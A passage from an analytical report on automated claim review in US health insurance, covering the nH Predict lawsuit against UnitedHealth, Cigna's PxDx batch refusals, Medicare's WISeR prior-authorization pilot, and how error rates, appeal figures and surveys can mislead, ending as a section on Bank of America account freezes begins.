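4. If the insurer refuses, the treating doctor can send more evidence, argue the case by telephone with one of the insurer's doctors (a peer-to-peer review) or appeal.

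Insurers mostly use software in the second step. It can pull facts from the notes, approve requests that plainly qualify and pass the rest on for review, sometimes with a recommendation. An insurer may therefore be right that its software never refuses anyone, even though the software determines which patients risk a refusal.

Insurers run similar checks during and after treatment. Three disputed systems act at different stages, and the patient's loss depends on the stage.

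| | nH Predict (UnitedHealth) | PxDx (Cigna) | WISeR (traditional Medicare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Predictive model | Fixed rule | Varies by vendor, with few details public |
| When it acts | During a stay in a nursing facility | After treatment | Before treatment, or before payment |
| What it produces | An estimated length of stay | A list of claims whose diagnosis does not match the procedure | An approval, or a case for a clinician to review |
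| Usual effect of a refusal | The patient leaves or pays for the stay | Somebody is left with a bill | The patient waits or goes without |

### The dispute over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022 and went to a nursing facility to recover. UnitedHealth insured him through a Medicare Advantage plan. According to the complaint his estate and others filed in November 2023, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and the family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died in 2023.

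The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a model from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The model compares a patient with earlier patients in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth ended coverage close to the predicted date regardless of what the patient's doctors advised, and that managers pressed employees to keep to the prediction.

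UnitedHealth says this rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company has publicly described the tool as a guide that helps staff, families and facilities plan a patient's care, and has said that medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could be partly true if doctors signed the notices but the staff who prepared them took the date from the model. HMRC's staff similarly suspended payments based on a travel flag.

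The case has narrowed to the question of who made the claim decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because the federal law governing Medicare Advantage overrides much state law on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and a court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on Medicare's coverage rules. Tunheim later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of those documents.

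The plaintiffs could therefore prove a breach without showing that any patient needed another week in the facility, though medical need would presumably matter when the court assessed damages. They could also lose even if many of the refusals were medically wrong, as long as physicians made them.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth asked to split discovery, the stage at which each side must produce evidence, so that the first part would cover only whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. On 9 March 2026, in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the magistrate judge told the company to produce documents on:

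- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- the oversight of the tool by the company's internal AI Review Board, including the names of the board's members;
- the savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) that the company projected when it acquired naviHealth;
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care;
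- government investigations of its use of AI in these claims.

Some of this material must go back to 2017, two years before the company began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after.

The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. The judge was not persuaded that these are relevant to a contract claim. That makes sense if the question is who decided to refuse care. But without them, the plaintiffs may learn what the developers intended but be unable to test how accurate the predictions were, or whether the model underestimated certain patients' needs.

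UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of current and former employees took part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. Even if the plaintiffs had every name, they might struggle to establish who chose the date a particular patient's coverage would end.

The case was more than two years old and still in discovery when the judge issued this order. No court had certified the class or ruled on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a question the judge expressly left for later.

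### Denial rates for care after a hospital stay

The judge also cited *Refusal of Recovery*, a report that the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2024. The staff obtained internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers and found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to the judge's summary, the rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

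The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the combined rate measures the tool's effect only roughly. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and a naviHealth witness declared that the company does not use nH Predict for either. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline because insurers relaxed their approval requirements early in the pandemic to free up hospital beds.

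The figures for skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth does use the tool, avoid both problems. The Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for these facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. This is the strongest statistical evidence in the dispute, but it does not isolate the model's effect. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and stricter reviewers could have raised the rate even without the model's predictions. UnitedHealth said that the Senate staff had mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

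### Cigna's batch refusals

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a much simpler system used by another large insurer, Cigna. The company keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify certain tests and procedures, and the system flags claims in which the two do not match. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusals in batches. According to company data that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Doctors may have spent longer on a few claims, but at that average they could have read hardly any of the patients' files.

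Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is sorting software rather than AI, covers common, low-cost tests and procedures, and helps the company pay doctors faster. It added that the check takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This last point has some merit, because the patient has already had the test and the harm is a bill, which a later payment can mostly remedy. But a patient who has received one such bill may hesitate to have the next test. The simplicity of the software is a weaker defence, because the main complaint was about doctors who signed without reading.

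In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over PxDx to proceed. As in the Lokken case, much depends on the plans' wording and on whether a doctor who approves a batch has made the decision that the plan assigns to a medical director.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Private insurers can keep most of their files secret until a court orders otherwise. The public can see more of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) because it is a federal programme, and people have a right to request its records under the Freedom of Information Act.

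The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the WISeR pilot in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Until then, traditional Medicare had required prior authorization, or advance approval, for only a short list of services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, CMS waived the legal limits on prior authorization under its authority to test new ways of paying for care. The pilot runs until the end of 2031 and applies to traditional Medicare, which covers about 6.4 million people in the six states.

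WISeR covers 13 medical services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that heal slowly. A private company in each state reviews the requests for approval, and CMS encourages it to use AI. Doctors may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the claim will then go through a medical review before Medicare pays, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor who skips the request therefore risks not being paid.

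CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, which it calls a "non-affirmation", but not every approval, so a vendor can let software approve a request without human review. This difference is sensible because a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs Medicare money. The requirement's value depends on how closely clinicians examine the refusals, which experiments on human reviewers address more directly than any of these records.

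### How the reviewers earn their money

The vendors receive a share of what CMS calls averted expenditures. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is the digital-rights group that sued for the records, puts the share at up to 20%. A law-firm summary in the National Law Review sets out how CMS works out the savings. Put together with the quality adjustment, a vendor's payment for one service is roughly

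*s* × *q* × *N* × *p*

where *N* is the number of requests that did not lead to a paid claim, *p* is the average that Medicare used to pay for the service in that region, *s* is the vendor's share, and *q* is an adjustment for the timeliness and accuracy of its decisions. A refusal does not count towards *N* if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, or if the patient wins an appeal.

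If Medicare used to pay $500 for an injection and the vendor's share is 20%, each refusal that stands earns the vendor $100 and each approval earns it nothing. CMS's reporting guide, one of the records EFF obtained, shows that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, so the $100 would fall to $90 at worst. A vendor whose payments were cut by 10% would still earn more if careless reviewing raised the number of refusals that stand by more than about 11%.

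This calculation leaves out some deterrents. The vendor has to pay a clinician to review each refusal, and CMS can withhold payment altogether or end the contract for poor performance. The rule on resubmissions and appeals also removes the reward for a mistaken refusal, but the vendor keeps its share if nobody contests the decision.

### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented a first batch of about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presented over 800 more in October. The second batch includes the letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors. Newsweek's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes these letters in detail.

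EFF opposes the programme as it stands and chose which pages to highlight, but the documents come from CMS and its contractors, and anyone can read them. The table combines information from these documents with figures for Texas and Oklahoma. The Texas figures come from the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which took them from the Washington Post. The Oklahoma figures come from the vendor's chief executive, who wrote to the online magazine Think Global Health.

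| State and vendor | Decisions and delays in the first months of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | About 62% of requests approved at first, 84% after a physician's review |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | 88% approved immediately; a physician and a nurse review the rest |
| Washington, Virtix Health | More refusals than approvals; some decision letters blank or incomplete |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Plan to approve every request until the software was ready; online portal still closed a month after its due date |
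| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for as long as 23 days |
| Arizona, Zyter | CMS learned by 27 February that providers and patients had received no decision letters |

Virtix and one other vendor together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. EFF describes this as a sign of unusually high refusal rates, which is plausible for Virtix, but the count doesn't give a combined rate for the two vendors without the total number of requests. Some of the refusals may also be about missing paperwork, which a doctor can supply, rather than the treatment itself.

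In Texas, the first stage of review held back 38 of every 100 requests, and physicians then approved 22 of those 38. This suggests that the physicians did not merely confirm the first-stage results, but it also means that more than half of the patients whose requests were held back waited unnecessarily. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but they are not directly comparable because they cover a much wider range of care, and CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. The Medicare Policy Initiative adds that the Texas figures cover a short period in one state.

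CMS gave vendors 72 hours to answer a routine request. Internal status reports show that they often missed this deadline, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. On 17 March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to a client alert from the law firm Parker Poe, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and told CMS that it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter pointed out that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others, and described its problems as technical and separate from its clinical reviews.

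About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. Since CMS would not postpone the start, the company wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available". Innovaccer had thus decided to refuse nobody, yet some of the most distressing complaints in the records come from Ohio. One practice had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that must accompany a claim, and had to cancel operations in the meantime. Another respondent had watched three patients cry at the bedside because no answer had come about a procedure to repair fractured vertebrae. Patients apparently suffered because Innovaccer's systems could not deliver the approvals on time.

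### Patients who waited and procedures that did not happen

The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* gives the fullest account of what patients went through, drawn from Washington. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, saw a neurosurgeon in February 2026, who recommended an epidural injection. He received a refusal on 4 March and an approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In between, he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He offered to pay for the injection himself but could not get it while the appeal was open. He could walk again after the injection.

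Edgerly's final record is an approval, so a count of refusals upheld on appeal would leave him out. It would also leave out Bill Curry, the Oklahoma cattle farmer whom Tahir interviewed. Curry got his usual injection, but only after making two trips instead of one and spending ten hours on the road.

Cantwell's office also published a survey in which 16 hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes WISeR, and the hospitals lose revenue when it stops a procedure, so both had reason to stress the worst cases. The report also compares the University of Washington's current wait for an answer, 15 to 20 days, with earlier approval times of one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. This comparison is doubtful because traditional Medicare rarely required approval before WISeR, and the earlier times are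 identical to CMS's deadlines for WISeR. Still, 15 to 20 days is far beyond those deadlines, and CMS's own records also show that Virtix was late.

Surveys and refusal rates cannot count the patients whose doctors never requested approval. A study by Hannah Neprash and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA comes closer to counting them. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* reports that they used a national database of health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Epidural injections fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%.

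The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of these did not fall, so some other change in the six states is unlikely to explain the result. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the vendors may have fixed their systems. Some injections may also have been delayed from the first quarter to the second.

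Neprash acknowledged that the study cannot establish whether patients needed the care they did not get. The 15% fall could mean that WISeR is removing waste, as CMS intends, or that people in pain are giving up. Michael Barnett, a co-author at Brown University, suggested in the university's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the programme may instead add a lot of paperwork and change little about who gets care.

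### CMS's defence and the votes in Congress

CMS argues that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules and only checks earlier whether a request meets them. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste, and notes that Medicare Advantage plans already use AI for such reviews. It also points to penalties for inappropriate refusals, in addition to the clinician's review and the loss of payment after a successful appeal. The released letters support part of this defence. CMS noticed the backlogs within weeks, set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. In April it also postponed two services, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to give the vendors more time.

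CMS went ahead in January after a vendor told it that the software was not ready. For most of the 13 services, a delay means weeks of pain rather than a lost chance of recovery, but CMS has considered adding others. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions.

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). The notice counts as a rule because it affects the rights and obligations of patients and those who treat them. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors. GAO ruled only on procedure and did not examine whether any refusal was wrong.

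GAO's decision allowed opponents to seek a quick vote on repeal. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines. But in June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred any federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, and a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 left the pilot running.

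### Software, payment or unfinished systems

Critics of WISeR tend to blame AI and the payment scheme together. Cantwell's report, for example, accuses vendors of using automated decisions to maximise profit. The released records better support the criticism of the payment scheme, because they include the terms on which CMS pays the vendors but little about the software. EFF requested any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent facts. Its inventory of the released records lists contracts, status reports and the applications of 66 companies, but no such tests.

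Even so, the payment scheme cannot be the whole explanation. The same basic formula applies in all six states, yet Virtix refused more than half of its requests, while Humata approved 88% immediately and Innovaccer planned to approve everything, which would earn it nothing. The vendors may differ in their software, their staff or how strictly they read the criteria, and the doctors in their states may ask for different services or send better notes. The formula could still have raised refusals everywhere, but comparing vendors who all work under it would not show that.

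A software engineer at one of the vendors, who spoke to Think Global Health anonymously, doubted that AI mattered much. The engineer said that the systems do little more than the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The claim about CMS employees conflicts with CMS's description, in which the vendors' clinicians review refusals, and with GAO's view that CMS handed the decisions over. When the magazine asked about refusal rates, Humata and Cohere referred it to CMS, which did not reply. It is therefore unclear from the outside who makes the final decision or how much the software influences it.

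Unfinished systems caused the delays in Ohio and the missing letters in Arizona. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes a billing mismatch in Arizona that led to doctors being refused payment after they had obtained an approval. An organisation that starts too early can cause all of these problems with ordinary software and a flat fee, without a bad model or a biased incentive.

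To find out what caused the refusals, an investigator would need the software's output and the clinician's decision for each request, and a new review of a sample by doctors who had seen neither. To test the effect of the payment scheme, CMS could send a random selection of the same requests to Medicare's regional contractors, who normally process its claims and are paid the cost of their reviews rather than a share of the savings. If the contractors used the same software, any difference in refusal rates would suggest an effect of the payment scheme or of the reviewers themselves.

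CMS plans to evaluate the pilot by comparing the six states with similar areas elsewhere and by surveying patients and doctors. That should give a better estimate of how much care people lose, and perhaps of what happens to their health. But the comparison can measure only the combined effect of the software, the new reviewers and the payment scheme, because each of the six states got all three at once.

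## What error rates, appeal figures and surveys can show

Lawsuits and released letters show how particular insurers and vendors behaved, but not how often automated refusals are wrong across all the cases a system handled. The published figures on that are easy to misread, partly because even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it acts against.

### Why a 99% accurate filter can be mostly wrong

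Suppose a bank runs 1,000,000 card payments through a fraud filter and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. The filter catches 95% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter sorts 989,960 payments correctly, so its maker could honestly advertise an accuracy of 99%. But only 950 of the 10,940 flagged payments are fraudulent. The filter's precision, the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, is about 9%, and for each fraud it catches it also flags more than ten legitimate payments. (Accuracy is a poor guide here in any case. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.)

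The low precision comes from the base rate, which is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the legitimate payments is a much larger number than 95% of the fraudulent ones. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

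Catching every fraud would raise the precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To raise it to 50%, the bank would have to reduce *f* from 1% to just under 0.1%. If 10% of the payments were fraudulent, the same filter would have a precision of 91%, so a developer who tests a filter on a sample rich in fraud may measure a much higher precision than the bank would get in use.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the bank does when it flags a payment. If it texts the customer to confirm the payment, nearly 10,000 people lose a few seconds each, which seems worthwhile to stop 950 frauds. If it freezes the account, some of those people can't pay for food or rent. HMRC's matches were much more precise, with 38% confirmed as ineligible in the first rollout, but HMRC stopped payments before checking with the recipients.

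A bank learns fairly quickly which payments it blocked by mistake, because customers call about them. An insurer that refuses to cover a scan may never learn whether the patient qualified for it unless someone appeals.

### The errors that survive an appeal

Appeals correct some wrongful denials, and a simple formula gives the number that remain. Let *D* be the number of denials, *w* the share of them that are wrong, *q* the chance that a wrong denial is appealed and *r* the chance that the appeal corrects it. The number of wrong denials still in force at the end is

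*D* · *w* · (1 − *q* · *r*)

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong, and patients appeal 10% of the wrong ones and win 80% of those appeals. Patients would then appeal 20 wrong denials and get 16 corrected, leaving 184 in place. A perfect appeals process would correct only four more, whereas doubling the share of wrong denials that patients appeal would correct 16 more. An insurer that handles appeals fairly and carefully can therefore still leave most of its wrong denials uncorrected if few patients appeal.

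The formula also counts a corrected error as harmless, even though the 16 patients who won still had to wait, as Michael Edgerly did for his injection, and their doctors had to do the extra paperwork.

Doctors usually decide whether to appeal a refusal, and they often choose not to. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 doctors in December 2024, and only one in five said they always appeal. Asked why not, 67% said past experience made them doubt they would win. Doctors also gave reasons unrelated to whether the refusal was right, with 55% saying they lacked the staff or time and 53% saying the patient could not wait.

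### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Private insurers in Medicare Advantage must report their decisions to CMS, so the programme is the best-documented part of American health insurance. The health policy organisation KFF analyses the data each year. The latest full set is in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the approximate counts below are calculated from its percentages.

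| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed | 11.5% of denials | about 470,000 |
| Overturned in full or in part | 80.7% of appeals | about 380,000 |
| Never appealed | 88.5% of denials | about 3.6 million |

Insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials, but only 11.5% of denials were appealed, so they reversed about 9% of all denials. The 80.7% doesn't mean that four in five denials are wrong.

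That figure allows rough bounds on *w*. Assuming for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of denials that were wrong ranges from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The number of surviving errors could therefore be anything from zero to 3.6 million. More precise appeal figures would not narrow this range, because they contain no information about whether the unappealed denials were right.

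The true figure is presumably well inside these bounds. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the unappealed denials are probably wrong less often than the appealed ones. How much less often is unclear, because many doctors say they lack the time to appeal.

Even the lower bound is uncertain. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request. In that case, the patient may have been entitled to the treatment all along, even though the insurer's decision was defensible on the papers it had. It makes sense to count such a case as an error when measuring what patients lost, but not when measuring how well the insurer's reviewers or software worked.

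The overturn rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In 2024 Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 51.0%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, or it may have been more willing to correct them. An insurer could improve its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals.

### Why the 2025 figures look worse

Federal rules now require insurers to post some of their results online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest companies. Six Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests, and 67% of appealed standard denials were overturned.

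The apparent sharp rise in denials and fall in successful appeals since 2024 may not be real, because the two years' figures were compiled differently. The 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers, and the appeal figure leaves out urgent requests. CMS tells insurers to include outside reviews in the appeal figure, while the older series covers only appeals to the insurer itself. KFF also had to weight each company by its number of members, because companies don't have to publish how many requests they received.

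A combined denial rate depends on whether insurers are weighted by requests or by members. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance three, so both issued nearly 13 denials per 100 members. If the two companies were the same size, their combined denial rate would be about 6% weighted by requests and 8.5% weighted by members. A low denial rate may only mean that an insurer requires approval for many routine treatments and nearly always grants it.

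Because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals either, nobody can repeat the 9% calculation for 2025.

The same data suggest that the appeals process itself affects how often denials are overturned. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care (privately run plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, both lower than in Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this prompts insurers to look harder at the first appeal. If so, the lower rates in the other plans could mean that more mistakes survive appeal there, rather than that insurers make fewer.

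### The inspector general's case review

Estimating *w* requires examining a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG, 2022) did this for Medicare Advantage. It sampled 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, all issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every case file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. After exclusions, 247 prior authorization cases and 183 payment cases remained, according to a legal summary co-written by Pandya.

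The reviewers found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have covered the care. HHS OIG identified two common causes. Insurers applied criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. They also said that requests lacked documentation when the records already on file were sufficient.

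Of the refused payments, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Most of these mistakes happened because staff overlooked something, such as a document, or because the insurer's processing system made an error. An insurer can make all of these mistakes without a predictive model, so the review shows that wrongful denials were fairly common under older methods, but it cannot be used to judge whether newer software has made things better or worse.

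The sample of 247 is small. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would put the true share between about 9% and 17%, and the stratified design would change this range somewhat. The sample also covers a single week more than seven years ago. Since the 2024 plan year, CMS has barred insurers from using prior authorization to apply stricter coverage rules than traditional Medicare's, which should have reduced one of the two causes.

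If the 13% applied to the 2024 figures, about 530,000 denials would have been wrong. About 150,000 of these would have gone uncorrected if all 380,000 reversals were of wrong denials, and all 530,000 would have if every successful appeal rested on new documents instead.

The lower number, 13%, is hard to believe. If only 13% of denials were errors, and appeals corrected errors in 9.3% of all denials, then at least 71% of wrongly refused patients must have appealed, compared with fewer than 3% of those rightly refused. Patients and doctors are surely better than chance at spotting a bad refusal, but probably not that much better. I suspect that many of the successful appeals supplied missing paperwork rather than corrected an insurer's error, though insurers may also have been wrong more often in 2024 than in 2019.

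The inspector general's cases support the same conclusion. Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research company, reports that insurers reversed about 3% of the prior authorization denials reviewed. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, about ten of every 100 denials were wrong and stayed in force.

### What insurers say about their use of AI

None of these figures show which denials involved software. The main source on that is a survey that 16 American states carried out from November 2024 to January 2025 under their legal powers to examine insurers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which the state regulators run jointly, analysed the answers. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 of 93 companies (84%) were using AI somewhere in their business.

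The survey's definition of AI included generalized linear models, a family of statistical methods much older than the current interest in AI. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) cautions that the results therefore describe insurers' predictive models in general. Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, chaired the group responsible for the survey. The definition left out software that follows a fixed set of rules, which seems to exclude Cigna's PxDx. The survey also covered individual, employer and student plans rather than Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict. Insurers could therefore have answered truthfully without mentioning either of these systems, which are behind the best-known lawsuits.

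The questions about prior authorization covered whether a company "currently use, plan to use, or is exploring" AI, and how far it had got. These are the answers from the 76 companies that sell individual plans.

| AI to review requests | For approval | For denial |
|---|---|---|
| Using, planning or exploring | 52 (68%) | 9 (12%) |
| Already in production | 29 (38%) | 4 (5%) |
| Still in research or trials | 23 (30%) | 5 (7%) |

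In its summary, NAIC describes the 12% as companies that use AI to deny requests, although more than half of them were still researching it. Anyone who quotes the summary will overstate the number of insurers that were running such a system by a factor of more than two.

However, the 5% figure may understate how many insurers let AI influence denials. One company said its model either approves a request or sends it to a human, so the company could truthfully report that it didn't use AI for denials even though the model determined which requests got a closer look. The count of 29 companies that already used AI to review requests for approval is probably more informative.

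Even that number is uncertain, because in another part of the survey only 18 companies said they had AI in production for prior authorization. NAIC also asked companies what percentage of their algorithms ran with no human involvement, and 54 of 84 answered zero. One respondent called this "a very poorly worded inquiry" and wondered whether to count Outlook's spelling checker.

The states promised not to use the answers to judge whether a company was obeying the law, and they keep each company's answers confidential. These assurances may have made insurers more candid, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from comparing an insurer's answers with its conduct. None of the questions described here would reveal an error rate, because a company would tick "in production" however often its model made mistakes.

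### What doctors believe

In the AMA's annual survey for 2024, 61% of doctors were concerned that AI "increases/will increase" denial rates. The AMA represents doctors and campaigns for limits on prior authorization. It recruited respondents from a panel run by Medscape, a medical news site, and kept only those who deal with prior authorization in a typical week. That is a sensible way to find doctors with experience of the process, but the results are weaker evidence about doctors in general.

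The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. A doctor who has seen no effect from AI but fears one in future would agree with the statement, as would a doctor who blames AI for recent refusals. The AMA made the finding sound more definite when it wrote in its press release, *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, that the same 61% were concerned that AI "is increasing" denials.

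The AMA repeated the survey in December 2025 and released the results in May 2026 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *Prior auth continues to crush physicians*, 2026). The share concerned about AI was 60%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*, so opinion had barely changed. This time the AMA described the concern as that AI "may further increase" denials, which is closer to the original question.

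Doctors can report how much time they spend on requests, about 13 hours a week for a doctor and staff together, but they may not know what caused a refusal, because an insurer's letter need not disclose whether software picked out the case. Their impressions of the trend are also hard to check. In the latest AMA survey, 74% said that denials had risen over five years. The denial rate in Medicare Advantage shows no clear trend, going from 7.4% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. But the number of denials rose from about 3.2 million in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024, and doctors may well notice the number rather than the rate. The AMA's question also covers other kinds of insurance.

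In the most alarming result, 26% of doctors said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, such as a hospital stay, permanent damage or death. This is a share of doctors, not of patients or requests, so a doctor counts after one such event, even though the average of 40 requests a week adds up to around 2,000 a year. The figure is good evidence that these events happen in many practices, but it can't be converted into a risk per request. It also covers prior authorization as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of software.

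Companies that sell the software get different survey results. Cohere Health, which reviews WISeR requests in Texas, sponsored a survey that found that providers trust AI in prior authorization, according to the managed-care journal AJMC. Both results may be accurate. A doctor can welcome software that approves a request within minutes and still worry about what it does to a harder case, so the answer depends a good deal on which kind of case the survey question brings to mind.

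A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using AI or similar technology. CMS plans to require figures for each type of service from the 2027 plan year. With both sets of figures, researchers could see whether denials concentrate where insurers use software most. They would still need another review like the inspector general's, with a larger and more recent sample, to find out how many of those denials were wrong.

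## Regulators' findings and complaints about frozen and closed accounts

American regulators ordered Bank of America to make repayments after examining how it handled reports of stolen unemployment benefits. In 2020 and 2021 the bank used a simple fraud filter to reject these reports, and it usually also froze the account of the person who had reported the theft. Other lockouts are harder for outsiders to judge, because banks often close accounts without giving a reason and most of the evidence on mistaken suspensions by online platforms comes from users' complaints.

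### What triggered a freeze at Bank of America

When the pandemic began, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards in 12 states, and in California it was the only bank that did so. Some criminals stole money from the cards of people entitled to benefits. Others obtained benefits fraudulently, spent them and then reported their own spending as theft so that the bank would pay them again.

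Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an American bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. It has ten business days to reach a finding. If it needs longer, it must provisionally return the disputed money, and can then take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases. The bank generally has to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

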